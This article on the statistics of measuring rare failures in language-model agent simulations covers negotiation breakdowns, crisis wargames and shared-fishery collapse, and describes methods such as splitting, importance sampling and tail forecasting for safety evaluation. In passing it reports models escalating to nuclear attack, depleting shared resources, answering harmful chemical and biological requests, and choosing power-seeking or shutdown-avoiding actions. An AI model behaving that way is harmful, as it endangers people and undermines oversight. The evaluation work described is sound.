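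so the observed rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. In 100,000 negotiations there would be 100 real breakdowns. The program would record 99 of them, along with 999 deals that it mistook for breakdowns.

More runs would not help, just as they would not fix an error in a game's design. The observed rate would settle at 1.098%, close to the 1% that would be observed for a model that never broke down.

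If researchers know the error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

But they need to know f precisely. If f is known only to be between 0.9% and 1.1%, the true breakdown rate in this example could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. Measuring f to within 0.05 percentage points would require manually checking about 152,000 deals.

Reading only the negotiations that the program records as breakdowns takes much less work. In the example, researchers would read 1,098 transcripts and discard the 999 mistakes, leaving a count of 99. The same approach reduced the count from three failures to one in the audit by Albayaydh and Zhao. However, it misses any breakdowns that the program recorded as deals, so researchers also have to check a sample of the deals. If they read 300 and find no breakdowns, the upper bound on the share of recorded deals that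 are really breakdowns is 1%, still ten times the true breakdown rate in this example.

### What large studies settle

The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* is one of the largest to report a breakdown rate. It covers 9,840 negotiations, but its headline agreement rate of 98.9% corresponds to 24 failures to agree in the 2,160 negotiations of its main experiment. A profitable contract was always possible, so each failure was a breakdown. The breakdown rate is 1.1%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.6%.

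Breakdown rates differed widely between models. The experiment had 16 combinations of buyer type, opening side and patience, and each model played each combination 15 times. The three weakest models had 23 of the 24 breakdowns, a rate of 3.2% over their 720 negotiations. The three mid-level models had one, and the three strongest had none. The upper bound on the strongest models' average rate across all combinations is therefore 0.4%. For a single model in a single combination, no breakdowns in 15 runs gives an upper bound of 18%.

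The study also used a second language model to check the recorded outcomes of 300 negotiations, including all 24 breakdowns. Its answers on whether there had been a deal matched the record every time, which is good evidence that the 24 breakdowns were real. Checking the other 276 does not rule out an error rate of up to 1.1% among the recorded deals, about as high as the breakdown rate itself. An error rate that high is unlikely, though, because the agents accepted offers in a fixed field that a program can read directly.

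The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, six times the rate at which they failed to reach a deal. The mid-level models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest models never did.

A large total can include many runs without a language model. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) reports 115,125 negotiations between freight brokers and carriers, of which 105,000 were between two rule-based programs. In another 2,250, a language model acted as the broker against programmed carriers and reached agreement 69.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. That margin treats the 2,250 negotiations as independent, but they were 225 different situations, each repeated ten times. If the repeats always ended the same way, the margin would be 6.0 points,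 so the true margin lies between the two.

The choice of opponents affected the failure rate much more than chance error did. The language-model broker reached agreement with 97.6% of the cooperative carriers but only 32.9% of the "hardliners", which barely lowered their price and walked away in the eighth round if the broker had not raised its offer enough. The overall failure rate of 30.4% is an average over equal numbers of five types of carrier. With only hardliners, the same broker would have failed about two times out of three, so the overall rate is of little use for predicting failures in a market with a different mix.

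The MIT-led competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations* is larger still, with 180,098 negotiations. If these were independent, the overall agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. But they came from only 451 agents, and an agent with an aggressive prompt is likely to reach an impasse with many opponents. The researchers therefore grouped the data by agent and by pair when they calculated confidence intervals. The competition is large enough to provide strong evidence about differences between prompts, such as the finding that warm agents reach more deals.

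The competition does not show how often language models in general fail to agree. In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, one of the highest agreement rates for any agent was 81%. Most agents must therefore have failed to agree about a fifth of the time or more, compared with 1.1% in the supply-chain study. The competition's prompts came from people trying to win prizes, while the supply-chain agents all had similar instructions. The competition also used only one model with one group of settings, so more negotiations of the same kind would not show how another model would behave. Each pair of agents met only twice in each scenario, which is far too few times to estimate how often a particular pair would fail to agree.

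## Estimating breakdowns too rare for ordinary runs

The largest bargaining studies can measure a breakdown rate near 1%, but plain repetition soon becomes too expensive for anything much rarer. With p for the true rate and n for the number of independent runs, the standard error as a share of the rate is

relative error = √[(1 − p) / (n × p)].

Estimating a breakdown rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 30% takes about 11,000 runs. Researchers can use fewer if they build up to a breakdown in stages, sample from a distribution in which breakdowns are more common, or extrapolate from less extreme results, but each of these methods can fail in ways that simply repeating runs cannot.

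### Reaching a catastrophe in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely outcome into several steps that are each fairly likely. Researchers choose intermediate levels of severity and run the simulation until some runs reach the lowest level. They save those runs at that point, restart many copies from the saved states, and count how many copies reach the next level. With two intermediate levels, the probability of the catastrophe is

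P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × P(catastrophe | level 2).

Suppose a crisis game can escalate from peace to a border clash, then limited nuclear use, then full nuclear war, and each step has a 10% chance of following the one before. The researchers start 300 runs, and about 30 reach a border clash. They restart each of these ten times from the clash, and about 30 of the 300 continuations reach limited nuclear use. Restarting each of those ten times from that point produces about 30 full nuclear wars. The estimated chance of full nuclear war is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 900 ordinary runs, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no full nuclear war.

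If all the continuations were independent, the relative variances of the steps would add up:

relative error ≈ √[3 × 0.9 / (300 × 0.1)] = √0.09 = 30%.

The 900 runs and continuations are therefore about as informative as 11,000 ordinary runs, and the continuations take less computation because they start partway through. The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. Estimating a 1-in-a-million probability of war would take six such steps, so 1,800 runs and continuations would give a relative error of about 42%. The same precision would take about 5.6 million ordinary runs.

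*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies splitting to simulated communication networks. Whenever a run reaches a new level, the method saves everything the simulator needs to restart from that point. For language-model agents, this would include the messages so far, each agent's private memory and the state of the game, which are easy to copy because they are mostly text. The copies also need fresh random draws as they continue, because at temperature zero they would mostly repeat one another.

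*Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), on the pricing of financial derivatives, describes a version that sets each level according to how far the simulations have progressed, so researchers do not have to fix the levels in advance. This version needs a score that measures progress toward the event and a final level that a simulation must reach for the event to occur.

### Jumps, shared histories and poor severity scales

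Splitting saves little when runs can skip the intermediate levels. In the crisis game by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack because a rival had acquired nuclear weapons, and many GovSim groups emptied the lake in the first month. Bargaining has a similar problem, because in the last round two agents can be one unit apart and still fail to agree.

If the example also had a 0.1% chance of going straight from peace to full war, the true probability would be about 0.2%. There would be a 74% chance that none of the first 300 runs took this route, and the estimate would then be about 0.1%, half the true probability. If one of the 300 did take it, the estimate would rise by 1/300, to about 0.43%. The estimates would average out to the true probability over many studies, but a single study produces only one estimate, which can be this far off.

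Copies of the same saved run are not independent either. If a leader has already decided in private to use nuclear weapons, most copies of that run will probably escalate. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 among ten copies, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 300 continuations count as about 55. If the correlation is this high in both of the later steps, the relative error doubles to about 60%. Plain repetition would reach that precision with about 2,800 runs, so splitting would reduce the number of runs by a factor of three instead of twelve. Researchers can measure the real error by repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the estimates, with each repetition counted as one independent unit.

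Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) found in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the choice of severity scale can decide whether splitting helps at all. They estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories continues one opening with text that a separate program rates as toxic. The true probability is about 1 in 80,000. At several points in the writing, their method groups the partial stories by a severity scale, copies stories in groups that have few and drops some from crowded groups. Each story carries a weight, and copying or dropping stories leaves a group's total weight unchanged. The estimate is the combined weight of the stories that end up toxic.

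Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any scale, even a random one. The scale does affect how widely the estimates vary. In the table, an efficiency of 2 means that plain sampling would need twice as many stories for the same precision:

| Severity scale | Repeats that estimated zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random grouping | 91.2% | 0.18 |
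| Toxicity of the text so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| The model's internal state early on, then toxicity | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Measuring the toxicity of the text so far, the obvious choice, did worse than plain sampling. The first few words of a story give little sign of where it is heading, so the method copied the wrong stories. A crisis game could have the same problem, since a state's latest public action may reveal little about its leader's plans.

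Even with the best scale, the estimates varied by more than their average. Each estimate used 14,336 stories. Plain sampling with that many stories would find no toxic story 84% of the time, so the method gave rough estimates where plain sampling would mostly have given zero. The reference value is also uncertain, because it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million. Liu and colleagues report 40 repeats, but the percentages of zeros in the table are possible only if the number of repeats was a multiple of 34.

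With splitting, researchers can reuse the results if they change the definition of the event. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity on another story opening, their better scales still gave estimates within 3% of the reference. A crisis study could likewise estimate the rates of tactical nuclear use and full strategic war from the same continuations.

### Sampling from an altered model

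Importance sampling makes the event more common and then corrects for having done so. Researchers draw N outputs from an altered distribution Q and weight each by how likely it was under the original distribution P. With h(y) equal to 1 if output y contains the event and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ).

If the altered model produces an output 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence of that output counts as one hundredth of an event. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every version of the event that the original can.

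A few very large weights can ruin the estimate. Suppose a war can start with a planned attack (probability 0.02%) or a panicked response to a false alarm (0.08%), for a total of 0.1%. The altered model produces a planned attack in half of its runs but a panicked response in only 1 in 100,000. Each planned attack then has a weight of 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004, and each panicked response has a weight of 0.0008/0.00001 = 80.

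About 99% of studies with 1,000 runs would include no panicked response. They would estimate the rate at about 0.02%, a fifth of the true value, with a margin of error of about 6% of the estimate. In the other 1%, a single panicked response would raise the estimate to about 8%, eighty times the true value. Researchers usually treat a narrow confidence interval as a sign of a reliable estimate, but the interval would be narrowest in the studies that missed the main cause of war.

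*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested importance sampling on five openly available models. For each of 313 harmful requests, the paper compared the method's estimated probability of a harmful answer with the rate in 10,000 ordinary answers. Importance sampling matched those rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison is a weak check of the rarest cases.

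The method did less well in the toxic-story test, where the event was about eight times rarer. The spread Liu and colleagues report for the method corresponds to an efficiency of about 0.6, which is worse than plain sampling. But they were testing it as a competitor to their own method, and its developers might have tuned it better.

A single answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In the ordinary answers that Angell and colleagues collected, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the top-scoring token. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. The estimated probability of a harmful answer also depended on wording. For one request to Phi-4, it was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

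### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They trained altered versions of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and estimated the probabilities of 319 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. In most of these events, a particular token appeared within the next 10 to 50 tokens. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain repetition, even with training included. For a typical GPT-2 event rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

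The gains were much smaller when an event required three different tokens, reaching 35 times for tokens in a fixed order and 11 times for tokens in any order. For a three-token sequence with a probability of 0.26%, training made the method use about 60 times as much computation as plain repetition. These events were less rare than most of the single-token ones, which partly explains the smaller gains. But a war between agents also depends on a combination of choices, so the three-token results are probably a better guide to how much computation importance sampling could save there.

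Another approach is to edit finished texts repeatedly. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut a text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and keep the new version with a probability that favors texts closer to the rare event. They then reweight the results to recover the original probabilities. They used this method to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could.

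The estimates for the rarest events were not yet stable, since doubling the number of edits changed some of them by nearly their full value. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the text approaches the event, which an all-or-nothing event does not provide. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their single-token events, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of an error

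An estimator that usually returns zero can look accurate if the measure of error is the absolute difference from a tiny true probability. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a better measure. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that is lowest on average for an honest best estimate. With q for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate, the penalty is

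∫ (t from q to p̂) (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. A tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive about the same penalty at α = 1.5, but at α = 2 the underestimate's penalty is almost five times the overestimate's.

Parulekar and Liu compared several estimators of how often random input makes a given token the model's top choice. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. At α = 1.5, a form of splitting they developed had the lowest penalty on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. At α = 2, a method that tends to overestimate did best. Two importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

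For a military deciding whether a model is safe enough to advise its staff, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, which favors the method that overestimates. The rankings may not hold for larger models or longer outputs. The reference values are also rough for the rarest events, since a probability of 1 in a billion corresponds to only about four events in 4.3 billion trials.

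### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely the worst of those 100,000 queries is to produce a harmful answer. Each query has its own probability of producing one, and the method extrapolates from the highest probabilities in the test set.

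It first converts each probability into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. For the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, which gives

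s_n = −(ln n + b) / a

and a forecast probability of exp(−exp(−s_n)).

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in queries lowers it by a quarter of its current value. The forecast probability for the worst query is therefore 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2.1% among 100,000.

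Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

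Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can read directly from the model. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues also looked at multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different descriptions of the model's job. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no description in the test set had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast matters most.

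The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones, and Jones and colleagues did not examine what happens when they don't. The distribution may shift as users find new uses for a model or change their requests after seeing its answers. In a crisis study, a forecast based on border disputes could be of little use in predicting the worst outcome of a coup. The line is also fitted to ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change it considerably.

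Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions for unseen queries using related statistics, but their test was easier than it sounds. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to the test set, so nearly every request must have had rewordings on both sides of the split. Keeping all the rewordings of a request on the same side would have tested more strictly how well the method predicts results for new requests.

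### Several agents over many turns

All of these language-model studies estimate a property of a single model's output. A brief search found no study that applies splitting to simulations with several language-model agents, though one may exist.

Importance sampling becomes harder when agents respond to one another. Angell and colleagues give, but have not tested, a formula for conversations with a simulated user. For each of the model's replies, divide the reply's probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one. The conversation's weight is the product of these ratios. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel because the same simulated user writes them in both cases.

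In a game between agents, every altered agent adds a factor to this product on every turn. Altering all eight nations in a 14-day game gives 112 factors. If the original model is 5% more likely than the altered one to give each reply in a run, the run's weight is 1.05¹¹², or about 236. Altering only one nation would leave 14 factors and a weight of about 2, but wars that begin without that nation would probably remain rare. Researchers also need the probability of each reply under both models, which many commercial services do not provide.

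Chance events in the game are easier to reweight, because the researchers set their probabilities. If the chance of an accidental escalation in Payne's game is 10%, researchers could double it to 20%. They would then multiply a run's weight by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for each accident and by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 each time an accident could have happened but didn't. This would produce more accidental wars without altering any model, but it wouldn't make deliberate wars easier to find.

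A technique that Yang and colleagues used to calculate their reference values could also help in some games. At every step of an ordinary output, they recorded the probability that the rare token would come next, and they added up these probabilities until the token appeared or the output ended. The average of this sum over many outputs equals the probability that the token appears. In a crisis game where each agent picks one action from a list, researchers could add up the probabilities of a full nuclear attack in the same way. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 at each of 112 decisions, a single peaceful run would give an estimate of about 0.11%.

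This works only if the model has not settled on an action before the probability is recorded. An agent that reasons at length before acting often has, so the recorded probability will be close to 0 or 1, and the sum will be little better than counting wars. The method also works poorly for a fishery, where collapse depends on the combined catch of several agents.

Extrapolation could treat each scenario as a query, but estimating the probability of war in 100 scenarios with 100 runs each takes 10,000 complete games. If the probability is below 1% in most scenarios, many will have no wars in their 100 runs, and the method needs ten scenarios with a rate above zero to fit its line.

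Splitting is the most practical of these methods to try on interacting agents, because it doesn't require altering the models or knowing token probabilities. It would still estimate the breakdown rate only for the game as designed. A good first test would be a simulated fishery that collapses gradually in about 1% of runs, since the splitting estimate could be compared with one from 3,000 ordinary runs, which would have a relative error of about 18%.

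## Planning and reporting a study of rare breakdowns

A study of rare breakdowns is easiest to plan by starting from the decision it will inform. Whoever commissions it has to specify the outcome, the exposure (one negotiation, one crisis or one year of use) and the highest rate they would tolerate. These choices determine how many runs the study needs.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

A small rate adds up over many uses. If each use has a probability p of breaking down, the chance of at least one breakdown in N independent uses is

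1 − (1 − p)^N.

At 0.1% per negotiation, 1,000 negotiations bring at least one breakdown about 63% of the time, and 5,000 do so more than 99% of the time. To keep the chance of any breakdown below some level a, the rate per use has to stay below

p = 1 − (1 − a)^(1/N) ≈ a / N.

A company with 1,000 supplier negotiations a year may not need this formula. If a breakdown only means finding another supplier, the company can plan for one a year and compare its cost with what the agent saves. A defense ministry cannot make up for a nuclear war with good results in other crises, so it has to limit the chance of even one. If it expects to consult a model in ten crises and accepts a 1% chance that any of them leads to nuclear war, the tolerable rate is about 0.1% per crisis. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than this takes about 3,000 runs with no breakdowns.

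Each run in the study should also last as long as the task will last in use. If the risk of collapse is the same every month, a fishery with a 10% chance of collapsing over twelve months has a 19% chance over twenty-four.

### From the cost of errors to a number of runs

The usual 95% confidence level doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the required confidence from the consequences of a mistake. Kaur's trials are single prompts used in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, but the calculation works equally well for complete runs.

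Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds, before the study, that the model is unsafe. Deployment makes sense once those odds have fallen to 1/L. The study therefore has to multiply them by a factor no larger than

τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

With even odds at the start and a mistake 100 times as costly as a delay, τ is 0.01.

How far n clean runs lower the odds depends on what a safe model would have done. If an unsafe model fails at rate p and a safe one at rate r × p, the factor is [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n, so the study needs

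n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)].

Kaur sets p at 1% and r at 0.5, which gives 915 runs. If a safe model never failed, r would be 0 and the formula would give 459 runs, the same as the ordinary zero-event calculation at 99% confidence. Setting r at 0.5 nearly doubles the number because a model that fails in 0.5% of runs is hard to tell apart from one that fails in 1%.

The number of runs needed depends less on how bad a mistake is relative to a delay than on the unsafe rate. Treating a mistake as 1,000 times as bad as a delay raises the number from 915 to 1,372, while lowering the unsafe rate to 0.1% raises it to 9,204. The number also depends on the starting odds, and someone who initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that the model is unsafe needs 478 runs.

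Requiring 915 clean runs would reject a safe model with a 0.5% failure rate about 99% of the time, a serious drawback that Kaur does not discuss. A better plan allows some failures. At these rates, each failure roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and it takes about 139 more clean runs to bring the odds back down. With 3,000 runs and up to 15 failures allowed, the safe model passes 57% of the time and the unsafe one about 0.2% of the time.

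The other way to use fewer runs is to define "safe" as a much lower failure rate. If a safe model fails in 0.1% of runs instead of 0.5%, 509 runs without a failure are enough, and such a model has a 60% chance of producing them.

### Dividing runs between scenarios and repeats

A study with a fixed budget can run a few scenarios many times or many scenarios a few times. With S scenarios and R runs of each, the variance of the average rate is

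σ²_between / S + σ²_within / (S × R),

where the groups are now scenarios and the items are runs. Extra repeats shrink only the second term.

GPT-4o's GovSim results, with 5, 1 and 2 survivals in five runs of each scenario, give rough values for both variances. The average variance within a scenario is about 0.167. The three observed rates have a variance of 0.173, of which 0.167/5 = 0.033 is chance, leaving 0.14 between scenarios. A budget of 300 runs would then give these standard errors:

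| Scenarios × repeats | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 21.7 |
| 10 × 30 | 12.1 |
| 30 × 10 | 7.2 |
| 60 × 5 | 5.4 |
| 300 × 1 | 3.2 |

With the original 15 runs, the standard error is 24.0 points. Adding 285 runs on the same three scenarios would lower it by about two points, while spreading the 300 runs over 60 scenarios would cut it by more than three-quarters. These figures apply to a claim about shared-resource problems in general. If the study is only about the three scenarios, the between-scenario term disappears and 100 repeats of each is a good design.

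The choice between more scenarios and more runs per scenario matters even more for rare events, which may depend on an unusual scenario. Suppose 1 scenario in 50 leads to nuclear war in half its runs and the others never do, for an overall rate of 1%. A study of 300 runs has a 6% chance of observing at least one war if it uses 3 scenarios with 100 runs each, 69% with 60 scenarios of 5 runs, and 95% with 300 scenarios of one run.

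One run per scenario is the most precise design for the average, but it cannot show whether a scenario that failed once would fail again. Writing and checking scenarios also takes work. If a new scenario costs c times as much as a run, the most economical number of repeats is

R = √(c × σ²_within / σ²_between).

With the GovSim values and scenarios that cost 20 times as much as a run, this comes to about five.

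The repeats can differ in incidental details. Jarmak cites work by Bouthillier and colleagues in which varying many such details at random gave nearly the same estimate as controlling each in turn, with about 51 times less computation. In a crisis game, each repeat could use different country names, a different order of options and a reworded prompt, so that the rate no longer depends on one arbitrary version of the game.

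More scenarios help only if they resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Finding no breakdowns in one set of situations puts no limit on how often they occur in another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two red-team benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, such benchmarks are supposed to differ from ordinary use, and Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare them with.

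### Predicting the precision from a pilot

Researchers rarely know the two variances in advance. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether a small pilot study can estimate them. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, one from each, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates, ten from each. In the second design, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

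A pilot on 15 other questions predicted that the second design would have 3.49 times the standard deviation of the first, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Both ratios are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. With only six pilot questions, predictions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

Sampling from only a few groups loses less information when the groups are alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the project explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical agent's results. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. For GovSim, the rough variances above put the scenario's share at 46%, which is closer to the share for the mathematics templates than to the share for the software projects.

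In the ten-template design of Qiu's study, intervals corrected with the pilot covered the true value only 76% of the time when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The chance of at least one war in 16 crises is the same kind of quantity, so a small pilot may not be enough to plan a study of it.

Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation of 100 problems, so it is worthwhile only if researchers use the estimates for several studies or already have earlier results. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs for estimating variation. If the true failure rate were 1%, 20 runs would include no failures 82% of the time, so a pilot for a rare outcome should record a measure that varies from run to run, such as the lowest stock a fishery reached.

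### What 300 and 3,000 runs cost

Piatti and colleagues estimate that a twelve-month GovSim run sends 680,000 tokens to the model and gets 124,000 back. Multiplying these counts by the prices that OpenAI listed in September 2026 and those in Anthropic's *Pricing* from October gives the last four rows of the table. The other rows use the costs per run that Piatti and colleagues and Curvo and colleagues reported at the time:

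| Model | Prices from | One run | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | $30 | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | $5 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| GPT-4o | January 2025 | $2.40 | $720 | $7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | January 2025 | $0.08 | $24 | $240 |
| GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | $13.00 | $3,900 | $39,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | $5.20 | $1,560 | $15,600 |
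| GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | $2.60 | $780 | $7,800 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Autumn 2026 | $0.13 | $39 | $390 |

The 2026 cost figures are probably too low for models that reason at length before answering, because companies bill reasoning as output. Five times as much output would raise the cost of a GPT-6 Astra run from $13 to about $38.

Discounts can lower the price. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, and OpenAI offers 30% off in a more recent price list for requests that may take up to two hours. A simulation that uses these discounts runs slowly, because each step depends on the one before. A GovSim month has one round of catches and up to ten messages, so a full run takes roughly 130 steps in sequence, or up to 11 days at two hours each. But all 300 runs can proceed at the same time.

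Time is a tighter limit for researchers who run models on their own machines. Piatti and colleagues needed about four hours for a complete run with an openly available model. On one such setup, 300 runs would take 50 days and 3,000 would take 500. A single language-model agent can account for most of a simulation's running time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for a classic model of neighborhood segregation. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds when every agent followed a simple rule and 8,917 seconds when one agent used a language model to classify its neighbors. At the slower speed, 3,000 runs would take about 15 days.

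Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to stop at five runs when testing one model in one setting. It is a stronger reason when a study has many conditions, because testing ten models 300 times each takes 3,000 runs. Curvo and colleagues, at a university, paid for their commercial models themselves.

### When a few runs are enough

Researchers often defend small studies as exploratory, which is a reasonable defense. One failure proves that failure is possible, and reading a few runs closely can show how it happens. A GovSim run produces about 93,000 words, which take around six hours to read. One person could read five runs in a week, but at that pace 300 would take more than a year.

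Transcripts contain information that a rate leaves out. Curvo and colleagues print a conversation from a lake fishery shared by four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent. In the first month, the GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons while the others caught 10 each. One of the others asked why, and another proposed the sustainable limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent caught 10 tons the next month. Groups of only GPT-4o-mini agents always emptied the lake, so the conversation suggests how a stronger model might prevent a collapse, which a larger study could test.

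A transcript can also mislead because someone chose which run to show. To illustrate their experiment with a greedy newcomer, Piatti and colleagues show a successful run, in which the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after talking with the group. But the resource collapsed in 10 of the 15 runs with a newcomer. Researchers can avoid this problem by printing every failure along with a few successes drawn at random.

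Calling a study exploratory doesn't justify using few runs if the study reports a survival rate to a tenth of a percentage point, ranks models by it, or offers it to policymakers as a measure of risk. "Survived 8 of 15 runs" is better than "53.3%" because it shows how little data there is. If the exploratory runs suggest a hypothesis, it should be tested on new runs.

### When to stop

Many studies fix the number of runs in advance, which keeps the calculations simple. Blando and colleagues instead used a program that adds runs until the 95% confidence interval is at most 10 percentage points wide. Twenty runs were enough because their outcome, the share of agents content with their neighborhood, hardly varied between runs. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50% would need about 384 runs.

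This rule is dangerous for rare events if the program uses the bell-curve interval. After 20 runs without a failure, that interval has zero width, so the study would stop and report a rate of exactly 0%. If the true rate were 5%, 20 runs would produce no failures 36% of the time. A stopping rule based on width should use an exact or Wilson interval.

Stopping at the first catastrophe is tempting, since the study has then shown that one can happen. But it changes the calculation, because the last run is a catastrophe by design. If the true rate is p, dividing one catastrophe by the number of runs gives on average

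p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p).

If studies stop at their first breakdown and report one divided by the number of runs as the breakdown rate, a true rate of 1% produces an average estimate of 4.7%, almost five times too high. Nearly one in ten such studies would stop within the first ten runs and report a rate of at least 10%.

The upper bound also depends on the stopping rule. Suppose the only catastrophe occurs in run 100. If the researchers had planned 100 runs, the 95% upper bound is 4.7%. If they had planned to stop at the first catastrophe, the bound is based on the 99 clean runs before it and is 3.0%. A reader who doesn't know the stopping rule can't tell which figure is correct. A Bayesian calculation with the same prior gives the same answer in both cases.

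To estimate the rate of catastrophes, researchers can continue a study until they have recorded a set number of them, k. The unbiased estimate is then (k − 1) / (n − 1), where n is the total number of runs. Stopping at the tenth catastrophe gives a relative error of about a third, but requires about 1,000 runs if the rate is 1%.

Researchers who want to check results before a study ends can plan the checks in advance and split the 5% error rate equally among them. With checks after 100, 200 and 300 runs, each would use a 98.3% confidence level. If none of the 300 runs breaks down, the upper bound on the breakdown rate is 1.4%, compared with 1.0% for a study that checked only once.

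### What to fix in advance

Kaur recommends publishing the types of harm, the rates the study should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule before anyone decides on deployment. For a simulation, the plan should also state the exact model version, the settings, the stopping rule and how the researchers will count unreadable runs. Otherwise they could make these choices after seeing which ones give better-looking results.

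The plan should specify what counts as one trial. If researchers adjust a crisis scenario after every run to try to provoke a war, Kaur would count all the runs together as one trial. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different person or seed and carrying nothing over from the earlier runs.

Kaur also recommends a positive control, a model already known to show the behavior. If a model that readily uses nuclear weapons in other games stays peaceful in the game being studied, a clean record for the model under test is little evidence of restraint. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the behavior in them.

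### A reporting checklist

Many published results omit the number of failures or the number of trials. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one yes-or-no harm measure with exact figures for both. None of the nine documents gave enough information to judge how strongly the trials were related.

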